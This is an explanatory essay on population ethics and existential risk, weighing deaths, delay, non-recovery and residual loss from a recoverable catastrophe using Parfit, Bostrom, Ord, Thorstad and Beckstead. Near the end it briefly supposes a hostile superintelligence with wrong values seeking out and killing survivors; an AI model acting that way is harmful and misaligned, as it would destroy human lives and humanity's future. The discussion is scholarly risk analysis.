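# How much long-term value a recoverable global catastrophe destroys

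## What a recoverable catastrophe is and what it can destroy

A global catastrophe is an event that does grave harm across the whole world, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. The very worst might kill everyone, while others might kill billions of people but leave survivors who rebuild. How bad a catastrophe with survivors would be depends heavily on whether one counts only the deaths or also the long future the survivors might have. Moral philosophers often begin with a comparison of three outcomes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

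Parfit expected most people to say that the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater", because the future could be so long. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. Parfit thought classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would agree with him because of the happiness that would be lost. He thought people who see little value in that sum would also agree, because they would regret losing the science, art and progress towards a just world that later centuries would have produced.

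Parfit's argument assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild, a premise he did not defend in that passage. One per cent of today's 8 billion people is 80 million. If those survivors never rebuilt, the war would also eliminate most of the billion years of possible civilization, and the gap between the war and extinction would shrink.

### Recoverable, existential, absorbing

A recoverable catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, but afterwards civilisation regains its former level and its long-term prospects. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* (2003) describes an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe in this sense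 can leave many people alive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of a war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives on at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never returns. Some economists use a narrower definition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) counts only a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero, which would leave out a permanent world of modestly contented farmers. Bostrom's wider definition suits a question about how much of the future's value is lost, since such a world would have lost nearly all of it.

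Extinction is also an absorbing state, a term from the mathematics of random processes for a state that a system never leaves once it has entered. Losing all his money is absorbing for a gambler because he can place no more bets, whereas a loss that leaves him some money is not. A collapse with no recovery is absorbing too. Real cases may only come close to being absorbing. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of ever falling. She would still class its arrival as an existential catastrophe, because so much probability has moved from very good futures to very bad ones.

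Calling a catastrophe recoverable is a forecast. Just after a war that killed half of humanity, an observer could count the dead and list the ruined cities, but could not know whether humanity would recover over the following decades or centuries. Greaves makes the corresponding point that someone judging a seemingly permanent dictatorship shortly after the takeover cannot know for certain that it is permanent. If an existential catastrophe is defined by the value that humanity actually goes on to lose, nobody can be sure in advance which events qualify. Greaves leans towards defining it by the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. She leaves the size of that fraction open and says that either 90% or 50% would do. People can apply this definition using the evidence they have at the time, although doing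 so still requires a forecast.

Because of the same difficulty, *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a 2015 blog post from the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets both standard labels aside and sorts events by death toll: those that kill hundreds of millions of people and those that kill everyone. The post argues that whether an event of the smaller kind is "existential" depends on long-term consequences that are very hard to predict. Its guess is that recovery is much more likely than not, but it doesn't assume that history would simply run again unchanged after a catastrophe. It compares our position to that of someone tending a sapling who has little experience of saplings and no idea how they grow. Cutting off 40% of the branches might not kill the sapling, but she couldn't be confident that it would still become a great redwood. The analogy gives good reason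 for doubt, but it is a poor guide to how much, since many trees survive a hard pruning.

### Whose loss counts

On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live. Suppose a couple could have a third child who would be happy, without making anyone else worse off. On the total view, the world is better if they have the child, just as it would be if someone already alive gained the same happiness.

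On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist whatever we choose. If the couple stop at two children, no third child exists to have missed anything, so the outcome is no worse. Parfit returned to this idea in an essay he sent to a journal in January 2017 but still regarded as unfinished. He described optimists who think most lives are well worth living but see nothing bad in the end of human history, because they hold that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody.

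The simplest person-affecting view is the present-generation view, on which only people alive now count. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to replace its lead pipes, and one resident is eight months pregnant. On the present-generation view, her child's health gives the council no reason to act until the birth. On a broader person-affecting view it already does, because the child will almost certainly be born whatever the council decides.

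The difference between these two views is small for a global catastrophe. Bostrom explains in a footnote that any action with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and therefore which people come into existence. A war that killed half of humanity would change who met whom, and when, almost everywhere, so practically everyone conceived in the following centuries would owe their existence to it. They might have harder lives than the people who would otherwise have lived, but the war would not have made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. Bostrom makes an exception for children already conceived when the event strikes, who are few compared with the billions alive.

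### State risk and transition risk

Risks also differ in how they depend on time. State risk accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. A family living on a flood plain faces roughly twice the chance of a flood in twenty years as in ten. Transition risk is the one-off danger of passing from one condition to another. A patient who needs an operation runs the risk of the anaesthetic once, and waiting longer for the operation does not by itself make the anaesthetic more dangerous.

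The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which the entry also calls step risks. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects asteroids. A state risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous condition sooner, whereas the case for delaying a transition depends on what the delay would change. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest case of transition risk. Waiting to launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, more safely would mean longer exposure to war and pandemics, so the choice of when to launch depends partly on how much value a recoverable catastrophe would destroy.

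### The four parts of the loss

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, picture the future as a curve showing some measure of civilisation's size over time. They leave the vertical axis unlabelled because people with different ethical views would want to measure different things. If the axis measures total welfare, the value of a future on the total view is the area under its curve. A catastrophe can reduce that area by causing a temporary dip when it strikes, by delaying everything that follows, by flattening the curve permanently, or by keeping the curve from rising as far as it would have, even after it regains its old height.

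Written as a sum, the expected loss is:

**Loss = D + T × v + q × V + (1 − q) × s × V**

D is the immediate deaths and suffering. T is the setback, the number of years by which the catastrophe delays everything that would have followed, and v is the value of each year of the future lost to that delay. If the future ends at a fixed date, such as the end of the Earth's habitable period, a civilisation that reaches every stage a century late loses a century at the end.

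V is the value of the whole future, which Greaves specifies as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. The non-recovery probability, q, is the chance that civilisation never recovers from a catastrophe that leaves survivors, so q × V is the expected loss from permanent collapse. The residual loss, s, is the share of the future's expected value that is missing even though civilisation regains its former level. For instance, a rebuilt world might be more warlike or more prone to tyranny. This loss can arise only if civilisation recovers, so it is multiplied by (1 − q).

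The sum is slightly inexact. The loss from delay applies only if civilisation recovers, so strictly it should be multiplied by (1 − q). And q × V somewhat overstates the loss from a permanent collapse, because people living after it would still have lives of some worth. Neither correction changes the sum much when q is small.

Parfit's comparison can leave out the deaths and the delay, because on the total view they are small compared with V. A war that kills 99% of people then destroys a share of the future's value equal to q + (1 − q) × s, and killing the remaining 1% destroys the rest. Parfit is right that the second loss is greater only if the first is less than half of the future's value. If s is zero, this requires a better than even chance that the 80 million survivors eventually rebuild, and the chance must be well above even for the second loss to be "very much greater".

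All four parts count on the total view, though V is so large that the terms containing it tend to dominate. On the present-generation view, nearly all the loss is in D, which includes the hardship of living survivors, because permanent collapse and worse prospects fall almost wholly on people who are not yet alive. Delay counts only to the extent that it affects living people, for example by postponing a medical advance that would have saved them. The broader person-affecting view adds the losses to children already conceived and little else, for the reason Bostrom gives. However, Baum and colleagues note that living people may care what becomes of humanity after they die, which gives even someone who counts only the living some reason to care about the later parts.

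### The reference case

A reference case with fixed numbers makes these differences easier to follow. In this case, a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. If it happens, it kills half of 8 billion people, sets technology back 100 years, and has a q of 1%. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for any real war or pandemic. The residual loss s has no assigned value yet.

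One occurrence kills 4 billion people. Bostrom used a round figure of 40 years of life lost per person when he considered sudden extinction, which would make the loss 160 billion years of life. The expected losses of value are 100 × v from the delay, 1% of V from the chance of permanent collapse, and a residual loss of 0.99 × s × V. Because the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 40 million deaths a year, and the annual chance of a collapse with no recovery is one in 10,000. This is a state risk, so it accumulates over time. If each year's chance is independent of the last, the probability of at least one 4-billion-death catastrophe is just under 10% over ten years and about 63% over a century.

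By Greaves's expected-value definition, the event would not be an existential catastrophe as long as s is small, because a loss of about 1% is not a large fraction of the future's expected value. By the actual-loss definition, it would have a 1% chance of turning out to be one.

How bad the reference catastrophe is compared with extinction depends on the moral view. On the present-generation view it is about half as bad, since half as many people die. On the total view it is about a hundredth as bad if s is zero and the delay is negligible. The second figure is sensitive to s. If a rebuilt civilisation could expect a future 1% less valuable than the one it lost, the residual loss would be about as large as the loss from permanent collapse, and the total loss would roughly double.

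## What a delay costs on the total view

On the total view, the reference catastrophe is about a hundredth as bad as extinction, assuming that a century's delay loses almost no value. Bostrom argues for this assumption, but he starts with a calculation that seems to show the opposite. He calls the value people fail to create by delaying space settlement "astronomical waste." On his lowest estimate, each second of delay loses more than a thousand times as many potential lives as there are people alive today.

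### Lives per second

Bostrom's calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars and makes two estimates of how many people each star could support. The higher estimate assumes that minds can run on computers. With technology that engineers have already outlined on paper, a civilisation might draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from one star. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so a star could sustain 10²⁵ minds at a time and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ a second in Bostrom's rounding.

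The lower estimate includes only biological humans. If an average star could support 10 billion (10¹⁰) of them, slightly more than the Earth does now, the supercluster would hold 10²³, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives.

Bostrom deliberately uses low inputs. He cites a published estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century but doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the wasted resources, and no known mechanism comes close. He also counts only one supercluster, since a larger region is more likely to have been partly settled by someone else first. His argument also assumes that the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable lives. But it might not do so, and if future lives were bad on average, a delay would be better on the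 total view.

On the total view, reducing existential risk matters more than hastening settlement, even though by these numbers settling one second sooner would do as much good as creating ten trillion happy people. Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. A delay loses only those years, whereas an existential catastrophe could come before humanity settles anything and lose nearly all of the billions. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point secures, in expectation, 1% of that whole span, so it would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

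This comparison doesn't depend on the number of people per star, because that number multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally. The amount of delay worth accepting for a given reduction in extinction risk is therefore the same whether the computational estimate is too high or too low. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total welfare can follow a simpler rule, "Minimize existential risk!", even when that means settling space later.

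### Amounts and shares

The reference catastrophe sets civilisation back 100 years, which is one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. On the biological estimate, such a future would contain 10³⁰ lives of a century each. The parts of the loss compare as follows.

| Part of the loss | Lives | Share of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity dies | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| A century's delay | 10²³ | 10⁻⁷ |
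| A 1% chance of no recovery | 10²⁸ | 10⁻² |

On the total view, a recoverable catastrophe destroys almost none of the future's value as a share, but the delay it causes still means that 10²³ lives never begin, about 25 trillion times as many as the catastrophe kills. The 4 billion deaths are equivalent to a delay of less than a thousandth of a second. It is therefore misleading to explain the small share by saying that the catastrophe is mostly a delay, because this suggests that the delay matters less than the deaths. On this view the delay is far worse, though both losses are small beside the whole future. This ordering follows from counting a life that never begins as the same kind of loss as a life cut short. A reader who cannot accept the ordering has a reason to doubt the total view, since the arithmetic is sound.

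Shares of the future's value are the right measure for choosing between two ways of protecting the same future, such as shelters that would shorten the setback and asteroid detection that would prevent extinction, because the future's total value cancels out of the comparison. Comparing the setback with another kind of loss, such as this year's deaths from malaria, calls for absolute amounts.

Each year that the hazard lasts, a 1% chance of a 100-year setback adds one year to the expected delay. That year of delay reduces the future's expected value by a billionth, while the year's chance of permanent collapse reduces it by one ten-thousandth.

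Later writers have blurred the distinction between delay and failure by using Bostrom's term "astronomical waste" for both. The EA Forum's entry on the term gives several examples, including Carl Shulman's reference to the expected astronomical waste "if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact". Such an impact would prevent expansion altogether, whereas the original term covered only the value lost when expansion is late. The entry proposes "astronomical stakes" for the value that depends on whether expansion happens at all. The difference is large enough to justify a second term, because an argument that astronomical waste is enormous supports speed in the original sense and safety in the later one, and the two aims can conflict.

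### A setback as a shifted curve

Treating a 100-year setback as the loss of 100 full years out of a billion is a simplification. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out what value a delay removes. Like Baum and colleagues, he measures the value of the future as the area under a curve whose height is the value humanity realises per year. This works for any theory on which value adds up and each piece of it belongs to a particular time, including the total view.

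A delay of T years slides the curve to the right. Sliding it leaves a gap at the beginning, which Ord fills with a flat stretch at the present level, as though history had paused. Everything in the middle still happens and lasts as long as it would have, so its shape makes no difference. What happens at the far end depends on whether humanity's last day has a fixed date. If it does, the last T years slide past that date and never occur. Humanity has gained T years at the present level and lost T years at the final one:

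**Cost of a delay with a fixed end = T × (final yearly value − present yearly value)**

The term in brackets is v from the four-part sum. Ord derives the formula for small advances in progress, and a delay reverses the sign. The formula is an approximation that holds when value changes slowly around the two dates.

The length of the future does not appear in the formula, so a civilisation that lasts ten times as long loses no more from a century's delay if its final level is the same, though it loses ten times as much from extinction. Ord considers a species that lasts a million years, which is typical. If humanity spends most of that time on a high plateau, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival, and he thinks the improvement is much easier to achieve. An improvement of one percentage point would then be worth 10,000 years of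 delay. The case for putting safety before speed therefore still holds if the future is a thousand times shorter than the one in the table.

Under the formula, a delay destroys no value if the final years are no better than the present ones. If humanity spreads over the Virgo Supercluster, the present level is negligible and the shortcut is accurate, but it may not be accurate if humanity stays on Earth. The victims of the reference catastrophe lose 160 billion years of life, which equals 20 years in the life of a world of 8 billion people. A clean 100-year delay destroys more value than that only if the final yearly value exceeds today's by more than a fifth. The delay therefore outweighs the deaths if the future is somewhat larger or happier than the present, but it outweighs them by trillions only if humanity settles the supercluster.

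The result changes if the delay also postpones humanity's end. The simplest example in Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* is a technology so destructive that its discovery inevitably leads to extinction soon afterwards. Setting all progress back a century also delays that discovery by a century, so humanity gains a hundred years at its present level and loses nothing later. Ord compares speeding up progress in such a world to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer, whereas a delay is like putting the song back.

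Asteroids and the death of the sun are fixed ends, while nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow slide into decadence are ends that a delay would postpone. Ord declines to say which kind is more likely. If the end has probability p of being fixed, the expected loss from a delay of length T is T × (p × final value − present value), which is positive whenever p exceeds the ratio of present to final value. In Ord's example, the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, so a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to make progress worth advancing. With 10²³ people at the end and 8 billion now, the threshold falls below one in a trillion. Hardly anyone could be confident enough to call the delay a benefit on those figures, although a low p would still shrink the expected loss in proportion.

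Ord mentions that a delay could also prolong exposure to a hazard that progress would eventually have removed. This is state risk, and it can destroy far more value than the delay itself. Suppose that reaching safety takes a hundred years longer, and that each year the reference hazard still has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a collapse with no recovery. The extra exposure adds about one percentage point to the chance of losing everything. In a billion-year future, that expected loss is about 100,000 times the direct loss from the delay.

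A real catastrophe also differs from a clean shift because the world would fall below its present level while the survivors rebuild. If the population stayed at 4 billion for the whole century and each survivor's life were as good as lives are now, 400 billion years of life would be lost. The deaths alone account for 160 billion of those years. The rest would have been lived by the children and grandchildren the dead would have had, and the total view counts those years in full. Hunger, disease and disorder would add to the loss. All these losses can be counted in D, the immediate deaths and suffering, if D is widened to include everything missing from the years of recovery. They are still tiny compared with 10²³ lives.

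The years of recovery matter much more if the catastrophe also postpones humanity's end by a century. Humanity then lives out its whole original future and has the century of recovery as well. On the total view, a catastrophe that killed 4 billion people would therefore be a net gain, unless lives during that century were on balance not worth living. Few people will believe this. The calculation assumes that the catastrophe delays every kind of progress by the same hundred years and that survivors then retrace the old path exactly. Ord warns that real changes move some kinds of progress more than others, and that such differences can affect the whole length of the future. If weapons recovered faster than institutions, for example, civilisation would have suffered more than a delay, and the difference would count towards the residual loss, s.

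### Space moving out of reach

A delay loses space as well as time. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It extends 16.5 billion light years in every direction and holds about 20 billion galaxies.

He calculates that the region loses about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second, which is about one part in 5 billion of the region each year. A civilisation that waited a million years to set out would lose 0.02% of the galaxies. It would lose 1% if it waited about 50 million years, and a fifth if it waited a billion. After 150 billion years it could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together. These proportions barely change if spacecraft can reach only 2%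 of the speed of light, because a slower civilisation starts with a smaller region and loses it at much the same relative rate.

The reference setback would therefore put about 300 galaxies out of reach, or one part in 50 million of what is now reachable. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) grants that the receding galaxies might suggest "a grand strategy of haste" but argues that the relative loss is what matters. A year's delay makes up for the galaxies it loses if it raises the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, or improves what people do in each galaxy by that much.

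Whether a century's delay loses more value through lost time or lost galaxies depends on how long the future is. In a billion-year future, the delay loses one part in 10 million through lost time and a fifth as much again through lost galaxies. Ord notes, however, that the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years. If civilisation lasted a trillion years, a century would be only one part in 10 billion of its time, and the lost galaxies would be by far the larger loss. The total loss would still be about one part in 50 million, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

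The EA Forum's entry on Bostrom's term reaches a similar figure with a rougher argument. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so we should expect it to lose no more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. A decade's delay would then lose at most about a billionth of that potential, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe would lose a thousandth in expectation.

Ord's figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy driving the universe's accelerating expansion has a constant density. He considers this model well supported but unsettled. If the expansion did not accelerate, these limits might not apply, and the loss of space would need to be recalculated.

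### Discounting, and value that levels off

All these comparisons give a year in the distant future the same weight as this one. Economists usually discount, which means counting a benefit for less the later it comes. Much of the case for discounting is that a dollar in fifty years is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can be invested and because people will probably be richer by then. Ord points out that neither reason applies to welfare. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means preferring good things sooner just because they are sooner, and Ord cites experimental evidence that people show roughly none of it when the benefits go to somebody else.

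Before comparing delay with extinction, Bostrom says that some degree of discounting would not change his conclusion that the waste is enormous. This holds at a discount rate of 1% a year if settlement is a thousand years away. On the biological estimate, the discounted loss from a century's delay would still be hundreds of millions of times as large as the loss from the 4 billion deaths. If settlement were ten thousand years away, the discounted loss would be less than a single life.

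His later conclusion, that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth millions of years of delay, is far more sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its present value by about 1%, so the same reduction in risk is worth about one year of delay. The reference setback would destroy nearly two-thirds of the future's discounted value, while the chance of no recovery would reduce it by 1%. The reduction in risk is worth 10 million years of delay only if the discount rate is no higher than about one part in a billion a year. Anyone who discounts welfare at a rate economists commonly use should therefore regard the setback as the main long-term loss from a recoverable catastrophe. The dispute is then over pure time preference, which most moral philosophers reject.

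Another doubt is whether extra people add as much value when the population is already large. A galaxy with a trillion inhabitants is perhaps not a hundred times better than one with 10 billion, because the smaller one already has much of what makes a civilisation worth having. Bostrom answers that his conclusion requires only that a significant part of value keep growing with population. Ord's graph allows a more exact answer, since a theory of this kind lowers the later part of the curve. Suppose that value levels off at twice the present yearly amount, however large the population. A century's delay then loses as much value as a hundred years of the world as it is now. That is five times the loss from the deaths, compared with trillions of times if value doesn't level off. But it is still about one ten-millionth of the future's total value, because that total has shrunk too. Diminishing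 returns at a given time therefore barely weaken the case for safety over speed.

Ord excludes views on which extra people matter less the more people have ever lived, because the value of a year would then depend on all the other years, which the graph cannot represent. On such a view, the last century of a very long future would be worth little, so a delay that removed it would destroy little value. The future as a whole would also be worth less, which would weaken the case against extinction.

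### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) challenges the premise that civilisation will survive for a billion years. Many who think it astronomically important to reduce existential risk also think that the risk is high. He argues that these beliefs are in tension, because if the risk is high and stays high, humanity probably has a short future, which is worth less effort to save.

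The simplest model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, the expected number of centuries humanity completes is four. If humanity were certain to survive this century, the expected number would be five, this one and four more. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk therefore adds 1% of 500 years in expectation, which is worth as much as avoiding a five-year delay. Bostrom's figure was over 10 million years.

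This model changes the order of the losses from the reference catastrophe. If the population is otherwise 8 billion throughout, the deaths destroy 20 years' worth of life, or 4% of a 500-year future, while the 1% chance of no recovery destroys an expected five years' worth. A hundred empty years would destroy a fifth of the future, but a clean delay would destroy no value by Ord's formula, because the model makes later centuries no better than this one. Someone who held the total view and believed in a permanent 20% risk would therefore judge the catastrophe mainly by its deaths and the thinly populated decades after them.

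The model may underestimate how much value later centuries could contain. *High risk, low reward* also covers versions in which the value of a century grows, and there the gains from reducing risk are real but not astronomical. At the same 20% risk, cutting this century's danger by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth half a century of present life if value grows linearly, 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time, and about 60 centuries if it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions.

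Growth affects the trade-off between safety and delay even less, because it increases the value at stake in both. If a civilisation faces a 20% risk of destruction each century, whatever its stage of development, starting to grow a century late means surviving one more century first. That cuts its expected value by 20%, however fast it then grows. Raising the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 81% increases expected value by 1.25%, which makes up for about six years of delay. A constant risk works just like a discount rate. *High risk, low reward* draws this parallel explicitly: opponents of giving great weight to the far future can appeal to risk instead of pure time preference.

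A fall in risk would restore the larger figures. The time of perils hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that risk is high now because technology has advanced faster than wisdom, but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose that risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century. Under the formula in *High risk, low reward*, the same cut from 20% to 18% is then worth 16 centuries, or 160 if later risk falls to 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries and later risk is 0.1%, the cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. An expected future of a billion years requires later risk to average about one in 10 million per century.

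The main question is whether risk could fall so far. Settling space could help because, as Ord argues, a civilisation with independent outposts around many stars would be far harder to destroy. *High risk, low reward* grants this for natural disasters, since an asteroid would strike only one planet, but cites an estimate that natural risk is only one in 10,000 per century, against one in six for all existential risks combined. An engineered disease or hostile artificial intelligence capable of overwhelming humanity on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Distances of many light years would give real protection, but expanding that far would take millennia. The paper also finds the arguments that humanity will grow wiser, and that richer societies will spend more on safety, too weak to support so steep a fall. It sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

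A stronger reply is that nobody knows the later risk, and an average over uncertain hazards gives great weight to the low ones, because those are the cases in which the future is long. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay answering Thorstad, illustrates this with two economists' estimates. Nicholas Stern put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought that at least ten times too high. A constant risk of 0.1% a year implies an expected future of 1,000 years, and a tenth of that risk implies 10,000. A person who found both equally credible would expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The essay also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

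Even a small chance of a very long future can make one percentage point of risk far worse than a century's delay. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a risk of 20% a century will last forever, and sees a 1% chance that the future will last a billion years once the present century is past. The expected future is then about 10 million years, and one percentage point of risk is as bad as a delay of about 100,000 years if all years are equally valuable. If the long future is also more populous, that figure rises towards 10 million. With all years equal, it falls to the hundred years of the reference setback only if the chance of the long future is about one in 100,000.

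This result does not settle the matter, because it depends on an unlikely future so large that it outweighs everything more probable. Some decision theorists distrust any reasoning with that structure. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also argues that correcting common errors in these calculations brings the value of reducing existential risk substantially below the leading estimates. But a 1% chance is not tiny, and Beckstead's remark suggests that even 1% may be too low. The loss from the century's delay therefore remains a minute share of the value the reference catastrophe puts at risk, unless the long future is very improbable or distant welfare counts for less.

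## The chance that civilisation never recovers

A century's delay destroys one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The reference catastrophe also has a 1% chance of leaving a civilisation that never recovers, and in expectation that chance destroys 1% of the future, or 100,000 times as much. The non-recovery probability, q, therefore matters far more on the total view than the length of the setback. The two losses are equal when q × V equals T × v:

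**Break-even q = (T × v) / V**

If every year of the future is worth the same, the break-even chance of no recovery, q, is the length of the setback divided by the length of the future. For a 100-year setback and a billion-year future, that is one in ten million. Counting the galaxies that pass out of reach during the century raises it only slightly, to about 1.2 in ten million. A shorter future raises it much more, to one in 10,000 if humanity would otherwise last a million years and to 1% if it would last 10,000. Discounting also raises it. At 1% a year, the setback removes nearly two-thirds of the future's present value, and q would have to exceed about 39% for the chance of no recovery to be the larger loss.

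If future value is not discounted and civilisation could last another billion years, anyone who thinks a century's delay is a greater expected loss than the risk of never recovering must be more than 99.99999% sure that civilisation would recover. It is hard to see what evidence could support such confidence. Small reductions in the risk are also very valuable. If stores of seeds and manuals lowered the chance of never recovering from 1% to 0.99%, the gain would equal that from preventing a thousand separate century-long setbacks.

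### Mass death and extinction compared

A q well above the break-even value also affects which catastrophes most threaten the long-term future. Nick Beckstead's 2015 GiveWell post opposes the view that people who care about that future should work almost exclusively on preventing extinction. People who hold this view think humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with its prospects much as they were. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argued that people are adaptable and that enough of them could already survive most disasters in stocked bunkers. Beckstead calls an event that kills hundreds of millions of people a level 1 event, and one that kills everyone a level 2 event.

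In Beckstead's argument, extinction adds its full probability to the long-term risk because it loses the whole future. Mass death (a level 1 event) adds its probability times q, the chance that civilisation never recovers. The two contributions are equal if q is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of mass death, so q must be 1% if mass death is a hundred times as likely as extinction and 10% if it is ten times as likely. Beckstead gives no figure for q or for how much more likely mass death is than extinction, but he believes the difference is large for nearly every hazard. For example, he thinks a nuclear war between the United States and Russia is much more likely to wreck civilisation for a time than to kill everyone through nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that soot from burning cities could cause. He also guesses that recovery is considerably more likely than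 not, and concludes that the total risks are roughly comparable.

In the reference case, the one-in-10,000 annual chance of permanent collapse is as great a threat to the future as a separate extinction risk of about 1% a century.

The most likely level 1 events are also the mildest. A pandemic that killed 300 million people, about 4% of the world, is more probable than one that killed 4 billion, but much less likely to end civilisation for good. The average q for all level 1 events would therefore be lower than the q of the reference catastrophe, perhaps by a large factor. Beckstead's conclusion can still hold if mild catastrophes are common enough, or if severe ones are much more likely than extinction.

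Beckstead makes a possible exception for advanced AI. Muehlhauser pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could seek out survivors, unlike a virus or a dust cloud. Beckstead thought extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong values might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe, such as one caused by people using AI to upset the balance between states. If the two are equally likely, the lesser catastrophe contributes as much long-term risk only if q, the chance that civilisation never recovers from it, is close to 1.

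Beckstead doesn't set q near zero, mostly because so little is known about recovery, which was the point of his comparison with a sapling. He says he would worry less if he thought progress was inevitable, but the historians he consulted disagree about whether it is. David Christian thought that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were almost bound to appear in a species that passes on so much knowledge. He noted that four regions with little contact with each other had developed along similar lines, at different speeds. Joel Mokyr thought that an unusual European scientific culture was necessary, and that without it nobody would have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

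A reader can disagree with Mokyr and still have a substantial q. Suppose she is 95% sure that Mokyr is wrong and progress would resume, but thinks that if he is right, the survivors have a one-in-five chance of never regaining a scientific culture. Her q is then 1%.

Carl Shulman, in a comment on the GiveWell post, agreed that the total risks are often comparable but pointed out that a donor also needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. If two risks are equally large, the next dollar should go to the more neglected one. Shulman suspected that institutions neglect extinction. They give it no extra weight for its long-run effects, and there is often hardly any scientific literature on the most extreme cases, such as nuclear winter or the worst climate change.

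Beckstead answered that his argument was about importance, and that in practice both kinds of event receive about equally little attention. Engineered pandemics, for instance, receive very little, whether they would kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone. He thought Shulman's point was strongest for shelters meant to let humanity recover from what would otherwise be extinction, but his own earlier research had found limited room for further work on them. Shulman accepted that neglect is one factor among several. Shelters might be cheap to improve, for example, or other programmes might already pay for them. Nothing in the exchange refutes Beckstead's claim about total risk, but that claim alone isn't enough to decide where to give.

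### Past disasters as evidence

History offers very few disasters on the scale of the reference case. Beckstead lists the deadliest candidates with these ranges:

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| 1918 influenza | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

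Even the range for the Black Death may be too high. The video channel A Happier World puts the death toll at about a tenth of the world's population, in a script that summarises the chapter on collapse in William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. It also says that no collapse on record killed more than 20%. If so, the reference catastrophe would kill at least two and a half times the share killed by any recorded collapse.

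Civilisation survived all four events, but they are weak precedents. The three modern ones each killed at most 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed far more, but it struck before the rapid scientific and economic progress of recent centuries had begun, when there were no laboratories or global supply chains to disrupt. One reader, Colin Rust, replied to Beckstead that the plague had helped the survivors in Western Europe, where labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom weakened. Beckstead thought his own point held even if Rust was right, because an industrial society might respond quite differently to the same loss.

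Local disasters are also limited as evidence because the places they hit can get outside help, and a world struck everywhere at once could not. Hiroshima lost about 140,000 people to the atomic bomb in 1945, but it could draw on the rest of Japan. A bank reopened and some trains ran within days, and the city regained its population within a decade. By contrast, according to A Happier World, Rome did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after its fall, although other cities and empires flourished in the meantime.

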